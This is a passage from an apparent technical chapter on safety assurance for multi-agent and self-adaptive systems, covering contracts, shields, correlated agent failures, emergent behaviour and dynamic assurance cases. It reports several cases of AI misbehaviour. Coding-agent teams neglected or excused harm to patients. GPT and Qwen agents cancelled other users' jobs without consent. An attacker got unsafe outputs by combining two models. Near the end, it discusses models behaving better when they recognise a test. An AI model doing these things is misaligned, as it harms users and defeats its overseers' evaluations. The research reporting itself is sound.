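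They tested this on a simulated warehouse robot that had to reach a dock while staying 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its path. Everything except the controller was fixed, including a perception system that was accurate only if the robot turned slowly while a person was in view. A requirement that described only the mission admitted 112 of 384 controller designs, and 88 of those could break the system's requirements when the neighbouring components worked at the limits of their contracts. The calculated requirement, with safety margins added for delayed and inexact sensor data, admitted 12 designs, all of them safe. It also rejected at least 12 other safe designs.

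Ordinary tests didn't reveal the difference. One of the 88 unsafe designs passed all 30 standard runs in the full simulator. In a harder setting that was still within the neighbours' contracts, it broke the distance limit in 6 of 22 runs and once came within 0.14 metres of the worker. The method requires every neighbour's contract, which is easy to arrange inside one robot but harder when each neighbour has a different owner.

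### Shields that rely on other agents

Suppose two learning robots, A and B, reach a doorway with no timetable for who goes first. Each can go or wait, and it is unsafe only if both go. Each robot has a shield that blocks unsafe actions. If the shields permit only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots will wait. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) let each shield rely on the other agents' promises, so A may go if B promises to wait.

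A program checks all the promises together before training:

1. It confirms that the promises jointly imply the safety rule for the group.
2. It builds a finite model that combines the environment with a monitor for each promise.
3. It removes every state in which a promise is broken. It then repeatedly removes states in which it can't give each agent a list of actions such that every combination of listed actions leads to a remaining state.
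4. If the starting state remains, it accepts the promises and gives each agent its lists.

This is a computational version of the doorway argument. The agents start in a safe state, and every permitted step leads to another safe state, so they don't need to communicate as they act.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six tasks:

| Task | Safety rule | Can ordinary shields enforce it? | Sets of promises checked | Accepted |
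|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | Keep a safe gap | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Trains on a single track | Avoid deadlock | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Foraging | Never try to load food without enough help | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Grid routing | Keep reserved routes clear | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| Warehouse | Make way for robots carrying requested shelves | No | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure plates | Keep a way back open for the runner | No | 2 | 1 |

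In the pressure-plate task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. If the runner's shield must allow for the others leaving their plates, it has to keep the runner from going through the doors. The contract requires the other two to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 learning methods, including independent learners, learners with penalties for violations, ordinary shields and a shielded central controller. In the three tasks where ordinary shields can enforce the rule, agents with contract shields earned more reward than those with ordinary shields and approached the central controller's performance. The researchers ran each setting three times, with two or three learning agents in each task. The safety guarantee comes from the proof, so it depends on how well the finite model matches the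 environment.

In these experiments, one program also chose the contract for all the agents, so they are parts of one system by Maier's second test. If the agents had independent owners, those owners would have to agree on the promises themselves.

### Contracts for mixed teams

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) add a deadline and a minimum probability of success to each contract. The contract describes a subtask, such as pressing a certain plate, and any agent that can meet the terms may take it on. A program assigns the subtasks, trains the agents, measures their success and reassigns subtasks where necessary.

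In one maze, three agents that moved like a chess king, knight and rook opened gates for one another. The king succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts at the first plate on the upper route and 55 per cent at the final step. The program switched the team to the lower route and later reassigned two of the king's subtasks there to the knight.

Klukas and Neary compared the contract method with three baselines on two button-pressing tasks and a shared kitchen. One baseline gave every agent the full task, another used a fixed division of labour, and the third chose among ten divisions. The contract method succeeded in all final tests across five training runs per task, while the baselines' success varied between tasks. In short timing trials, the baselines took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. They also used a different learning algorithm, so contracts may not explain the difference.

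The contracts define the probability of success from the worst possible starting state. An engineer can therefore multiply the probabilities along a chain, because each step is at least as likely to succeed as its contract states, whatever the outcome of the earlier steps. But Klukas and Neary estimated the probabilities from 128 trials with sampled starting states and don't claim that they are guaranteed minimums. Even if all 128 trials succeeded, the failure rate could still be 2.3 per cent per subtask, or about 13 per cent over six subtasks. The method also assumes that idle agents don't obstruct the others, which would be false if a robot stopped in a doorway.

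### Certificates that systems exchange when they meet

Robots from different makers may meet in a corridor with no engineer present to compare their contracts. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) for such cases. Before a system is released, engineers approve several guarantees for it and the conditions each one requires. A condition may concern another system's guarantee or something the system can measure itself. When systems meet, they exchange this information, and a program selects the strongest guarantee whose conditions hold.

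Robot A's certificate might contain three options:

- A crosses at normal speed if B guarantees to stay out during A's turns and their clocks differ by less than 5 seconds.
- A crosses at a crawl, ready to stop on contact, if its bumper sensor works.
- Otherwise A does not enter.

The 5-second limit comes from the spare time in each 20-second turn. If B's clock is 7 seconds off, A crosses very slowly. The engineers have already done the safety analysis, so the robots only check the conditions.

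Kabir and Papadopoulos object that contracts prepared for each scenario work only for combinations that somebody foresaw. They propose that each system carry a model of how it can fail, which may include conditional certificates, and that the systems combine these models at runtime. In their example, three factory robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. If a tool breaks, the combined model determines whether the robots can keep their current division of work, can divide it differently, or must stop production. When two of the robots could only tighten screws, the model correctly indicated that production must stop.

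The example illustrates the exchange but is a weak test of unforeseen combinations, because three robots with three tools each have only 512 combinations of working and broken tools, and engineers could have listed them all. Both kinds of certificate depend on truthful information from the partner. A digital signature can prove who issued a certificate, but not that the tests behind it were sound.

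### Dependence between agents

If ten steps must all succeed and each is 99 per cent reliable, the chain succeeds 90.4 per cent of the time when failures are independent and 90 per cent in the worst case, when failures never coincide. Assuming independence therefore makes little difference here compared with the worst case. It matters much more when three reviewers check the same work and each misses 10 per cent of faults. Together they miss 0.1 per cent if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they all miss the same faults.

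The cause is the same in both cases. For two agents,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the agents tend to fail together. Failing together helps a chain, because fewer missions contain any failure at all. For reviewers it removes the benefit of having more than one.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured this dependence over 18,000 retail and financial missions. One language-model agent passed its work to another, and ordinary code checked whether each had met its contract. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, while the second ran the same model, a smaller one from the same vendor or one from a different vendor:

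| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Same vendor, other model | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| Different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions where at least one failed. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the pairs by their odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that the second fails when the first succeeds. The ratio was about 780 for pairs using the same model, 130 for different models from the same vendor and 110 for models from different vendors. Changing the model clearly made the agents' failures less dependent on each other, but changing the vendor as well made no clear difference.

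The advice to choose a different model for redundancy is sensible but may not help much. Joint failures fell only from 36.3 to 33.1 per cent with a different vendor's model, and they rose with the weaker model from the same vendor. Some joint failures may occur because the second agent inherits the first one's mistakes. But agents that worked separately also tended to fail together, perhaps because some missions are hard for any model.

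### A minimum for the whole group

If the agents have never run together as a complete system, Bhardwaj and colleagues can still calculate a minimum reliability without assuming independence. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60 per cent of missions, and every pair succeeds together on 46.5 per cent. Among the missions where A succeeds, B's successes and C's successes must overlap on at least

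46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 per cent

of all missions. Without the figures for pairs, the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

For larger groups, a program searches all 2ᵐ patterns of success and failure for m agents to find the lowest probability of joint success consistent with the measurements, allowing for sampling error. With four agents and 717 missions, this minimum was 24.6 per cent when the measurements covered single agents and pairs, and 41.2 per cent when they also covered groups of three. All four agents succeeded on 53.3 per cent of missions. An ordinary lower confidence bound on that figure would be about 50 per cent, so testing the whole group gives a tighter bound where it is possible.

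Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence can give a higher figure that is wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose individual and pairwise success rates matched the fitted model, but all three succeeded together on 33.0 per cent of missions, not the 39.2 per cent the model implied. The model's 95 per cent lower bound was correct in 72 of 200 trials with 250 missions each. It was correct in only 2 of 200 trials with 2,000 missions each, because the extra data narrowed the model's uncertainty around the wrong figure.

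### Partners that change what their promises mean

Any such figure applies only to the tested missions, model versions and arrangement of agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that a model upgrade invalidates it. A guarantee based on contracts can also fail if a partner adapts. Suppose B is updated so that "outside the doorway" means that its front wheels are through, even if it is towing a trailer. The wording of B's contract stays the same, but A can now hit the trailer.

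Natural language makes this harder to detect. A program can check that a message contains a time in seconds, but not that two agents mean the same thing by "I'll be out shortly". Bhardwaj and colleagues note that contract methods for ordinary software don't transfer directly to language-model agents, because prompts have no fixed types and the agents' behaviour varies between runs.

One reply is to renegotiate, as Damera and colleagues did when they changed a neighbour's contract and recalculated the controller's requirement. After they allowed perception data to be 0.8 seconds old instead of 0.4, none of the 288 designs in that test qualified. Learning this before installation is useful, but it depends on the neighbour reporting the change.

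Runtime checks can catch changes that nobody announces. A sensor in the doorway could detect B's trailer whatever B means by "outside". For software agents, a monitor can check the structured calls they make to tools, but it can't detect reasoning that never leads to a call. It therefore seems wise to put anything a guarantee depends on into structured fields and use free text for the rest. But a check protects A only if it detects the problem before A enters.

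Checked transitions deal with the moment of change. Suppose the robots agree to extend their turns from 20 to 30 seconds, but A switches first. A may enter at second 12 and leave at second 27, so it is still inside when B enters at second 20. Each timetable is safe only if both robots follow it. Gopinath requires that a move between versions preserve unfinished obligations and required abilities, that the systems' states and assumptions be compatible, and that the matching checks be in place. In the proposed protocol, each system prepares its new state while keeping the old one, and they all switch in a single step once they all agree.

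Gopinath proved in Lean that if every component and every connection between components meets its local conditions, the whole hierarchy meets its specification. The proof covers a mathematical model, and the version that would run across separate computers is still a proposal. The approach also needs a coordinator above the systems to check that they agree. A hospital could provide one for its doorways, but on a public road the car makers would first have to agree on who runs it.

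## Behaviour that appears only when AI systems interact

A contract can cover only the interactions that somebody thought of. In spring 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, for more than a million dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a program for the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the rival seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

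0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

an increase of about 27 per cent a day. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. At 27 per cent a day, it would have taken about 51 days to climb back to the peak.

Both rules made sense on their own. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than the only other new copy. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath to make a profit. Each program did what its owner wanted and would have passed a test against a list of fixed rival prices.

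### A definition that engineers can test

Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, calls behaviour emergent if it is not easily predictable from the behaviour of the components. That is hard to test, because it depends on who is predicting. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) offers a sharper definition. Let F* be the specification that the designer intends for the whole, and F₁ to Fₙ the specifications of the individual agents. Behaviour is emergent when

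F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ Fₙ holds but F* does not,

where ∧ means "and". To test for it, an engineer writes down F*, runs the systems together and looks for a run in which every part passes and the whole fails. For the booksellers, F₁ and F₂ are the two pricing rules, and F* might be that the book never costs more than $1,000. Starting from $134.97, the pair would break F* on the ninth day.

This definition covers only unwanted behaviour. *Emergence*, an entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, uses the word more broadly. It counts controlled flight as emergent because flight needs wings, propulsion and a control system together.

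How early an engineer can find such a failure depends on what she knows about the parts. With a complete model of both pricing programs, she can predict it by multiplying two numbers. With 50 sellers, minimum prices and irregular delays, she might know every rule but have no formula for next month's price, so she would have to simulate the market. Language-model agents are harder still to predict because they compose their messages as they go. A simulation of them shows what happened in a sample of runs, and the next run may contain messages that appeared in none of those.

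*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a group effect that tests of single agents would miss completely. In the experiment, each agent in a group of nine chose where to send a request, and the group could complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. Both conditions used exactly the same set of prompts overall, and agents running the model Sol chose option A about equally often in each (160 and 158 times out of 216). Yet groups with different numbers completed 7.25 jobs on average, while groups with a common number completed only 5.12. The conditions differed only in which agents worked together, so testing agents one at a time could not have revealed the difference.

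### Teams that are less careful than a single agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal conflicts with a business goal. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget would cover treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of them had sepsis, the agents could not meet both goals.

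A single agent wrote the whole program, while in the team a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message one another. All agents in a run used the same model, one of five from Anthropic, and the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

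The ranking changed in a second task, recommending 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good team result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well the team will do on another. The scores also measure caution more than skill, because a program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis.

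Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Coders kept to their own modules, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or pass it on.

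The researchers then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the plain team remained after accounting for those three behaviours:

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (points) | Gain that the behaviours don't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
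| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious, since it barely changed how often anyone tested the whole program.

These figures probably make the explanation seem better established than it is. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The success of adding a lead is better evidence, because the researchers decided which teams had one.

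The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. They brought the sepsis teams to the level of single agents. The news teams came within a few points of that level, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points short. The lead alone gave uneven results on two of the five models in the sepsis task. Reviewing each module did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither making every coder responsible for safety nor requiring coders to report concerns to the manager closed the sepsis gap.

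The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with something unethical, such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's. The gaps were smaller with the other models. All the models in the study belong to Anthropic's Claude family, so other companies' models may behave differently.

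### One agent for each user

Agents in those teams shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different users but draw on the same resource. They compared teams, in which each user had a separate agent, with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings were:

| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
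|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight computing budget | Share of best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Test machines before a software release | Share of best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip for which one user had made a special request. For all the models tested, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

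The agents in these teams could send each other messages. Without messages, the research teams achieved only 7 per cent of the best value. But the clinic teams did better without messages than with them (81.0 against 69.5 per cent in the runs that allow a comparison), perhaps because their agents could still read shared patient notes.

The causes differed between settings. In the research teams, a smaller share of agents took part as the group grew. With Sonnet 5, the share fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a good group score can hide harm to individual users. Among the personal assistants, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but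 it had entered that agent's context by the time of the order in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs.

Remedies worked when they addressed the cause of the failure. In the research setting, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value made Claude teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. For the personal assistants, letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference. When the researchers repeated failed Opus 5 runs, 47.4 per cent succeeded with such a lead and 45.5 per cent with no change. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1 per cent.

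In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator reached 84.3 per cent without those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that teams are better. A coordinator also has to see every user's request, which competing owners may not allow.

### Interfaces that agents write as they go

Engineers usually test the parts of a system, then the subsystems, then the whole. Each stage relies on the results of the previous one and has to examine only what is new. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to find out what they assume. Staged testing assumes that a part's behaviour in tests reliably predicts its behaviour once installed, and that engineers know how the parts will interact.

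A written interface supports both assumptions in ordinary software. If the interface defines a message as containing a distance between 0 and 200 metres, a tester can try the whole range. When language-model agents communicate, the sender composes each message during operation and the receiver interprets it. The tester therefore can't know which inputs an agent will get, and an agent with a memory may respond differently to the same message later.

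Richard and colleagues give the example of a military planning system with separate agents for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each may produce a valid plan, but the three plans may assume different troop positions and timetables. The contradiction arises only when another agent combines the plans, so testing a single planner can't find it.

The argument rests on how such systems work, not on tests of military ones, but the sepsis results fit it well. Tests of parts are still a cheap way to find faults in those parts. They no longer justify the step from tested parts to a trustworthy whole. To rebuild that step, Richard and colleagues propose that developers gather evidence for four claims:

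- Confidence in the parts carries over to the assembled system, and engineers can measure any difference, bound it and trace it to a design choice.
- Engineers can observe and describe the messages that pass between the parts.
- They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread.
- They can detect and describe capabilities or goals that appear only in the group.

Richard and colleagues find that the published record does not support any broad claim about how such a system will behave. Narrower claims are possible, but many of the methods are new and nobody has validated them for military use.

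### Testing and monitoring the whole

Engineers can simulate the whole system to try different designs. Suppose they have four design choices, such as the model and who may message whom, with three options each. That makes 81 possible designs, but a well-chosen set of nine includes every pair of options from different choices at least once. Such a set can miss a failure that needs three particular options together, and it is not known how common those failures are in teams of agents.

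Every design also needs many runs, because the same team can succeed once and fail the next time. Distinguishing an 85 per cent success rate from a 90 per cent one takes about 680 runs of each design. One pass through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios with an Opus 5 team used 3.4 billion tokens. At that rate, 680 runs of an average scenario would use about 31 billion tokens.

Fault injection lets engineers learn how errors spread using fewer resources. They insert a known error into a message, such as a wrong date, and record which agents correct it and which repeat it. Richard and colleagues warn that an error gains authority each time an agent relays it. If each of five agents in a chain independently caught half the errors that reached it, about 3 per cent would get through. If the first agent caught half but the other four caught only a tenth because they rely on earlier agents'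 checks, about 33 per cent would get through.

Engineers should also test the assembled system by attacking it. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone.

In operation, monitors can track properties of the group, such as the share of agents that are active, how often they all make the same choice, or whether any of them has tested the finished product. The choice of baseline affects what a monitor detects. The fly book's price doubled every three days, but an alarm set for rises of more than 50 per cent in a day would never have gone off. Comparing the price with a fixed reference, such as the $35.54 price of the cheapest used copy, would have exposed the problem early.

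Statistics can also help show whether a group effect exists. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study of groups of ten agents that made guesses and learned only whether the group as a whole was too high or too low. The test detects synergy, which is information that the agents' records contain jointly but not separately. For example, you need to see both coins to know whether they match. Groups without special instructions showed strong synergy but little coordination, and synergy alone did not predict success. A monitor that detects a group effect therefore still needs a specification such as F* to determine whether the effect is harmful.

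### Systems that integrate themselves

Some systems connect during operation, with no engineer present to test the result. Bellman, Botev and colleagues (2018) argue in *Self-improving System Integration* that standard integration testing is no longer feasible when systems can join, leave and change their goals. They propose that each system keep checking how well it fits in, partly by looking for hidden influences from its neighbours.

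Esterle, Porter and Woodcock (2021), in *Verification and Uncertainties in Self-integrating System*, illustrate the difficulty with an example in which four robots have to link into a certain shape. After three have connected, a stranger's robot joins and completes the shape. An outside observer could confirm that the shape is right, but checking that the structure is stable requires information from the stranger. The robots may also fail to detect that the shape is complete, in which case the fourth of the original robots joins and spoils it.

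Replacing software during operation causes a similar problem. If a new component takes control of two others that are already running, they may be in a combination of states that nobody has tested. Esterle and colleagues suggest measuring how far a possible combination is from those engineers have verified, so that a system can steer towards better-tested ones, but they don't yet have such a measure.

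*Automated Integration of Potentially Hazardous Open Systems* (Rushby, 2017) describes four levels of difficulty in integrating systems, based on work by Trapp and Schneider. At the first and easiest level, each system is safe in any surroundings. At the second, the systems make assumptions about each other, so they have to exchange models and prove that those assumptions hold. At the third, an assumption fails, and a program has to create a monitor that blocks the troublesome cases. At the fourth, the combination has a hazard that neither system has alone. For example, a surgical laser and an anaesthesia machine may each be safe, but the laser can start a fire in the extra oxygen that the machine supplies.

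Rushby proposes that a program search for such hazards when the systems meet. A shared model of the surroundings would include the rule that a source of energy and a large flow of oxygen can together cause a fire. The laser's model would list the energy and the machine's model the oxygen, so the search would find the danger and could disable the laser while the oxygen is flowing. As far as Rushby knew in 2017, nobody had built such a search. The search could find only hazards whose ingredients somebody had recorded, but a whole industry could add to the shared model after each accident.

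### Emergent or only untested?

Critics object that "emergent" is often just a name for an interaction that nobody tested. In the slides *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby asks whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected and answers, "Probably the latter". Rushby is right about the booksellers. Anyone who had run the two programs together would have seen the price climb within days, and a maximum price in either program would have stopped it. The laser fire also follows from two known facts. Calling such failures emergent doesn't explain them, and it can make an ordinary gap in testing look like bad luck.

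The sepsis teams are a harder case for the critics. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system did not fix the problem, as it should have if the only fault had been a requirement missing from each coder's instructions. Giving one coder that responsibility, with authority over every file, helped much more. The more effective remedy was a change in how the group was organised, which supports Rushby's further point that it may be useful to treat failures in sufficiently complicated systems as different in kind from the usual ones.

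When agents compose their own messages, some interactions will remain untested, so an engineer can't avoid emergent failures by working through a list of interactions to test. She can still write a requirement for the whole system and test the system against it. Anyone who calls a failure emergent in an incident report should therefore state which system-level requirement it broke and whether anyone had tested for it.

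## Assurance cases that change with the system

Before a system goes into use, somebody has to decide that it is good enough, usually from a mixture of proofs, test results and error rates. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision as a structured argument, with evidence, for a specific claim about a system in a specific use. If the system adapts, the case has to change too, because its evidence may be out of date or one of its premises may have become false.

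### Claim, context, argument and evidence

A very small assurance case for the medical-assistance service might look like this:

- Claim: at most 0.5 per cent of calls for analysis lead to a failed alarm.
- Context: one hospital, with its present workflow and alarm provider.
- Argument: this failure requires a successful analysis, a result that calls for an alarm, and a failure by the alarm provider, so the product of the three probabilities gives the risk.
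- Evidence: the call records behind the probabilities, and a calculated risk of 0.48 per cent.

A test report would contain only the records, such as 20 failed alarms out of 500. A proof would show that 0.48 per cent follows from the three probabilities. Neither gives a reason to believe that the records are recent enough, that the hospital runs the workflow in the model, or that 0.5 per cent is low enough for patients. An assurance case has to give those reasons, and a reader may accept every number but still reject one of the reasons.

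Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold the claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and circles hold the evidence. Other shapes record context, assumptions and justifications. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a heating system. The top goal is that its software is safe at all times. Below it are three smaller goals: the control function is safe (supported by simulation), the monitoring function is safe (supported by testing), and the two are independent (supported by formal proof). Without independence, one fault could disable both functions, even though each had passed its own check.

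GSN also has symbols for goals that still lack details or evidence. A dynamic assurance case uses these placeholders for what nobody can know before release. A program fills them in during operation and updates them each time the system changes, so the case describes the current configuration.

### ENTRUST's seven stages

ENTRUST is a method by Calinescu and colleagues for developing a self-adaptive controller together with its assurance case. Their main example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the sea, such as its salinity. For every 10 metres travelled, the vehicle should take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements and use at most 120 joules to power its sensors. If several configurations meet both requirements, it should choose the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy use and travel time. If the controller finds no valid configuration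 within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, the vehicle must stop.

The first five stages take place before the mission and the last two during it:

1. Engineers build the models. Four state machines with clocks represent the steps of the adaptation loop, and a Markov chain represents the sensors, with their measurement rates left blank.
2. A model checker called UPPAAL examines the state machines. It confirms nine general properties, such as that the controller never gets stuck, and also that the controller selects a speed of zero when the 2 seconds run out.
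3. Engineers fill in part of a standard GSN argument. The evidence for the emergency stop is already complete, while the goals for measurements, energy and cost keep their placeholders.
4. Engineers assemble the controller. A tested program runs the verified state machines directly, so nobody has to translate them into code and risk introducing errors.
5. They install it with the vehicle at rest and all sensors off, a state that satisfies the stopping rule.
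6. When a sensor's rate changes, the controller enters the new rate in the Markov chain, uses the probabilistic model checker PRISM to find valid configurations, and switches to the cheapest.
7. A program puts the new results into the placeholders and stores that version of the case.

This example of the sixth stage uses invented numbers. Suppose two sensors each take 3 measurements a second, 90 per cent of the measurements are accurate enough, and each measurement uses 3 joules. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle covers 10 metres in 5 seconds, and the sensors make an average of 27 accurate measurements and use 90 joules. If one sensor slows to 1 measurement a second, the average drops to 18, which is too few. Slowing the vehicle to 1.6 metres per second raises the average to 22.5, for 75 joules, if accuracy stays the same. The program then replaces the old results in the assurance case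 with these and leaves the structure of the argument unchanged.

In the simulated missions, a vehicle with a fixed configuration reportedly took only 7 to 15 accurate measurements per 10 metres during sensor faults. Checking a configuration reportedly took less than 10 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds each, the controller can check 200 configurations before it has to stop. Three sensors have seven useful on-off combinations, so the controller can try 28 speeds with each, but six sensors have 63 combinations, which leaves time for only three speeds with each.

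The time each check takes also rises exponentially as the system grows. The chain has seven states per sensor, so three sensors have up to 343 joint states and six have up to about 118,000. The stopping rule still holds when the system is too large to check in time, but the vehicle might then spend much of its mission stopped.

Calinescu and colleagues also applied ENTRUST to a currency-trading system that chooses among outside services. If the controller finds no valid combination of services within 2 seconds, the system skips the trade.

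### What the method takes for granted

Calinescu and colleagues assume that the vehicle's existing software and its requirements are correct, and leave both to established assurance methods. Two goals in their argument also need support from elsewhere: that engineers have identified the relevant ways the system can fail, and that the vehicle carries out the controller's commands properly. The evidence that UPPAAL and PRISM work correctly is mainly their long record of use. It makes sense not to redo the assurance of a whole submarine for a new controller, but a completed ENTRUST case can still contain a serious mistake.

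The measurement requirement may be an example. In English, the vehicle should take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres. The formula that PRISM checks requires only that the average be at least 20. If measurements arrive at random and the average is 22.5, about 27 per cent of the 10-metre stretches will have fewer than 20 measurements, and if the average is exactly 20, 47 per cent will. Both configurations pass the check. Whether this matters depends on what the scientists need the data for, which they cannot determine by running PRISM again.

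### Reopening a claim

ENTRUST updates its evidence when the system reconfigures itself. A claim can also lose its support when an assumption about the environment becomes false, even if the system has not changed. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that covers design, operation and later updates. Engineers attach machine-readable notes to the goals in a GSN argument. A note may contain the condition that a monitor should check, the lowest acceptable confidence in the goal, or the estimated cost of replacing its evidence.

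Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. It slows down when the radiation exceeds one threshold, and stops and waits to be retrieved when it exceeds a second. Suppose one goal is that the robot always stops in time, on the assumption that a radiation reading arrives every two seconds. If a monitor then records a ten-second gap between readings, it marks the goal "Reopened" and attaches the log.

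Engineers next collect the log, any incident reports and a record of recent changes to the system. They use the links between the goals and the models to help sort the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. For each goal that is no longer valid, they decide whether it needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, and they set priorities by cost and importance to safety. Once the new evidence is in place, they close the goal again and give it a new version number.

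This should save work. A survey cited by Abeywickrama and colleagues found that engineers maintain safety cases mostly by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors, and tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects. But the saving depends on the links being complete. If nobody recorded that the robot's route planner also uses the radiation readings, the planner's goal stays closed when it should reopen.

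So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design phase. Their software regenerates the argument when PRISM's results change, but engineers still link the results of a second model checker by hand. The monitors and the update procedure have only been proposed, so there is no evidence yet of how often they would reopen the right goals. Someone must also decide what the robot may do while a goal is open. It could halt, as ENTRUST's vehicle does, but halting isn't acceptable for every system. A hospital, for example, can't go without its alarm service for a week while engineers repair the argument.

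### Recording reasons for doubt

A monitor can detect a false assumption only if somebody wrote the assumption down. Engineers can also write down defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of a case. A defeater may contradict the claim, as a recording of the robot driving on through high radiation would. It may discredit the evidence, for example if the radiation sensor was badly calibrated during the tests. Or it may show that the evidence, even if sound, does not establish the claim. The underwater vehicle's requirement has a defeater of this kind, because PRISM's result can be correct without showing that the vehicle takes 20 measurements in every stretch.

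Engineers then try to answer each defeater with further evidence or a narrower claim. Any they can't answer stay in the case, where the person who approves the system can see them. This helps counter the habit of collecting only favourable evidence, although the defeaters can cover only doubts that somebody has thought of.

An AI model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. This defeater is unusually hard to answer. More tests of the same kind don't remove the doubt, because the model may recognise those as well. In March, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and raised the concern that awareness of being tested weakens the evidence about the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering later models,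 lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Putting a number on confidence

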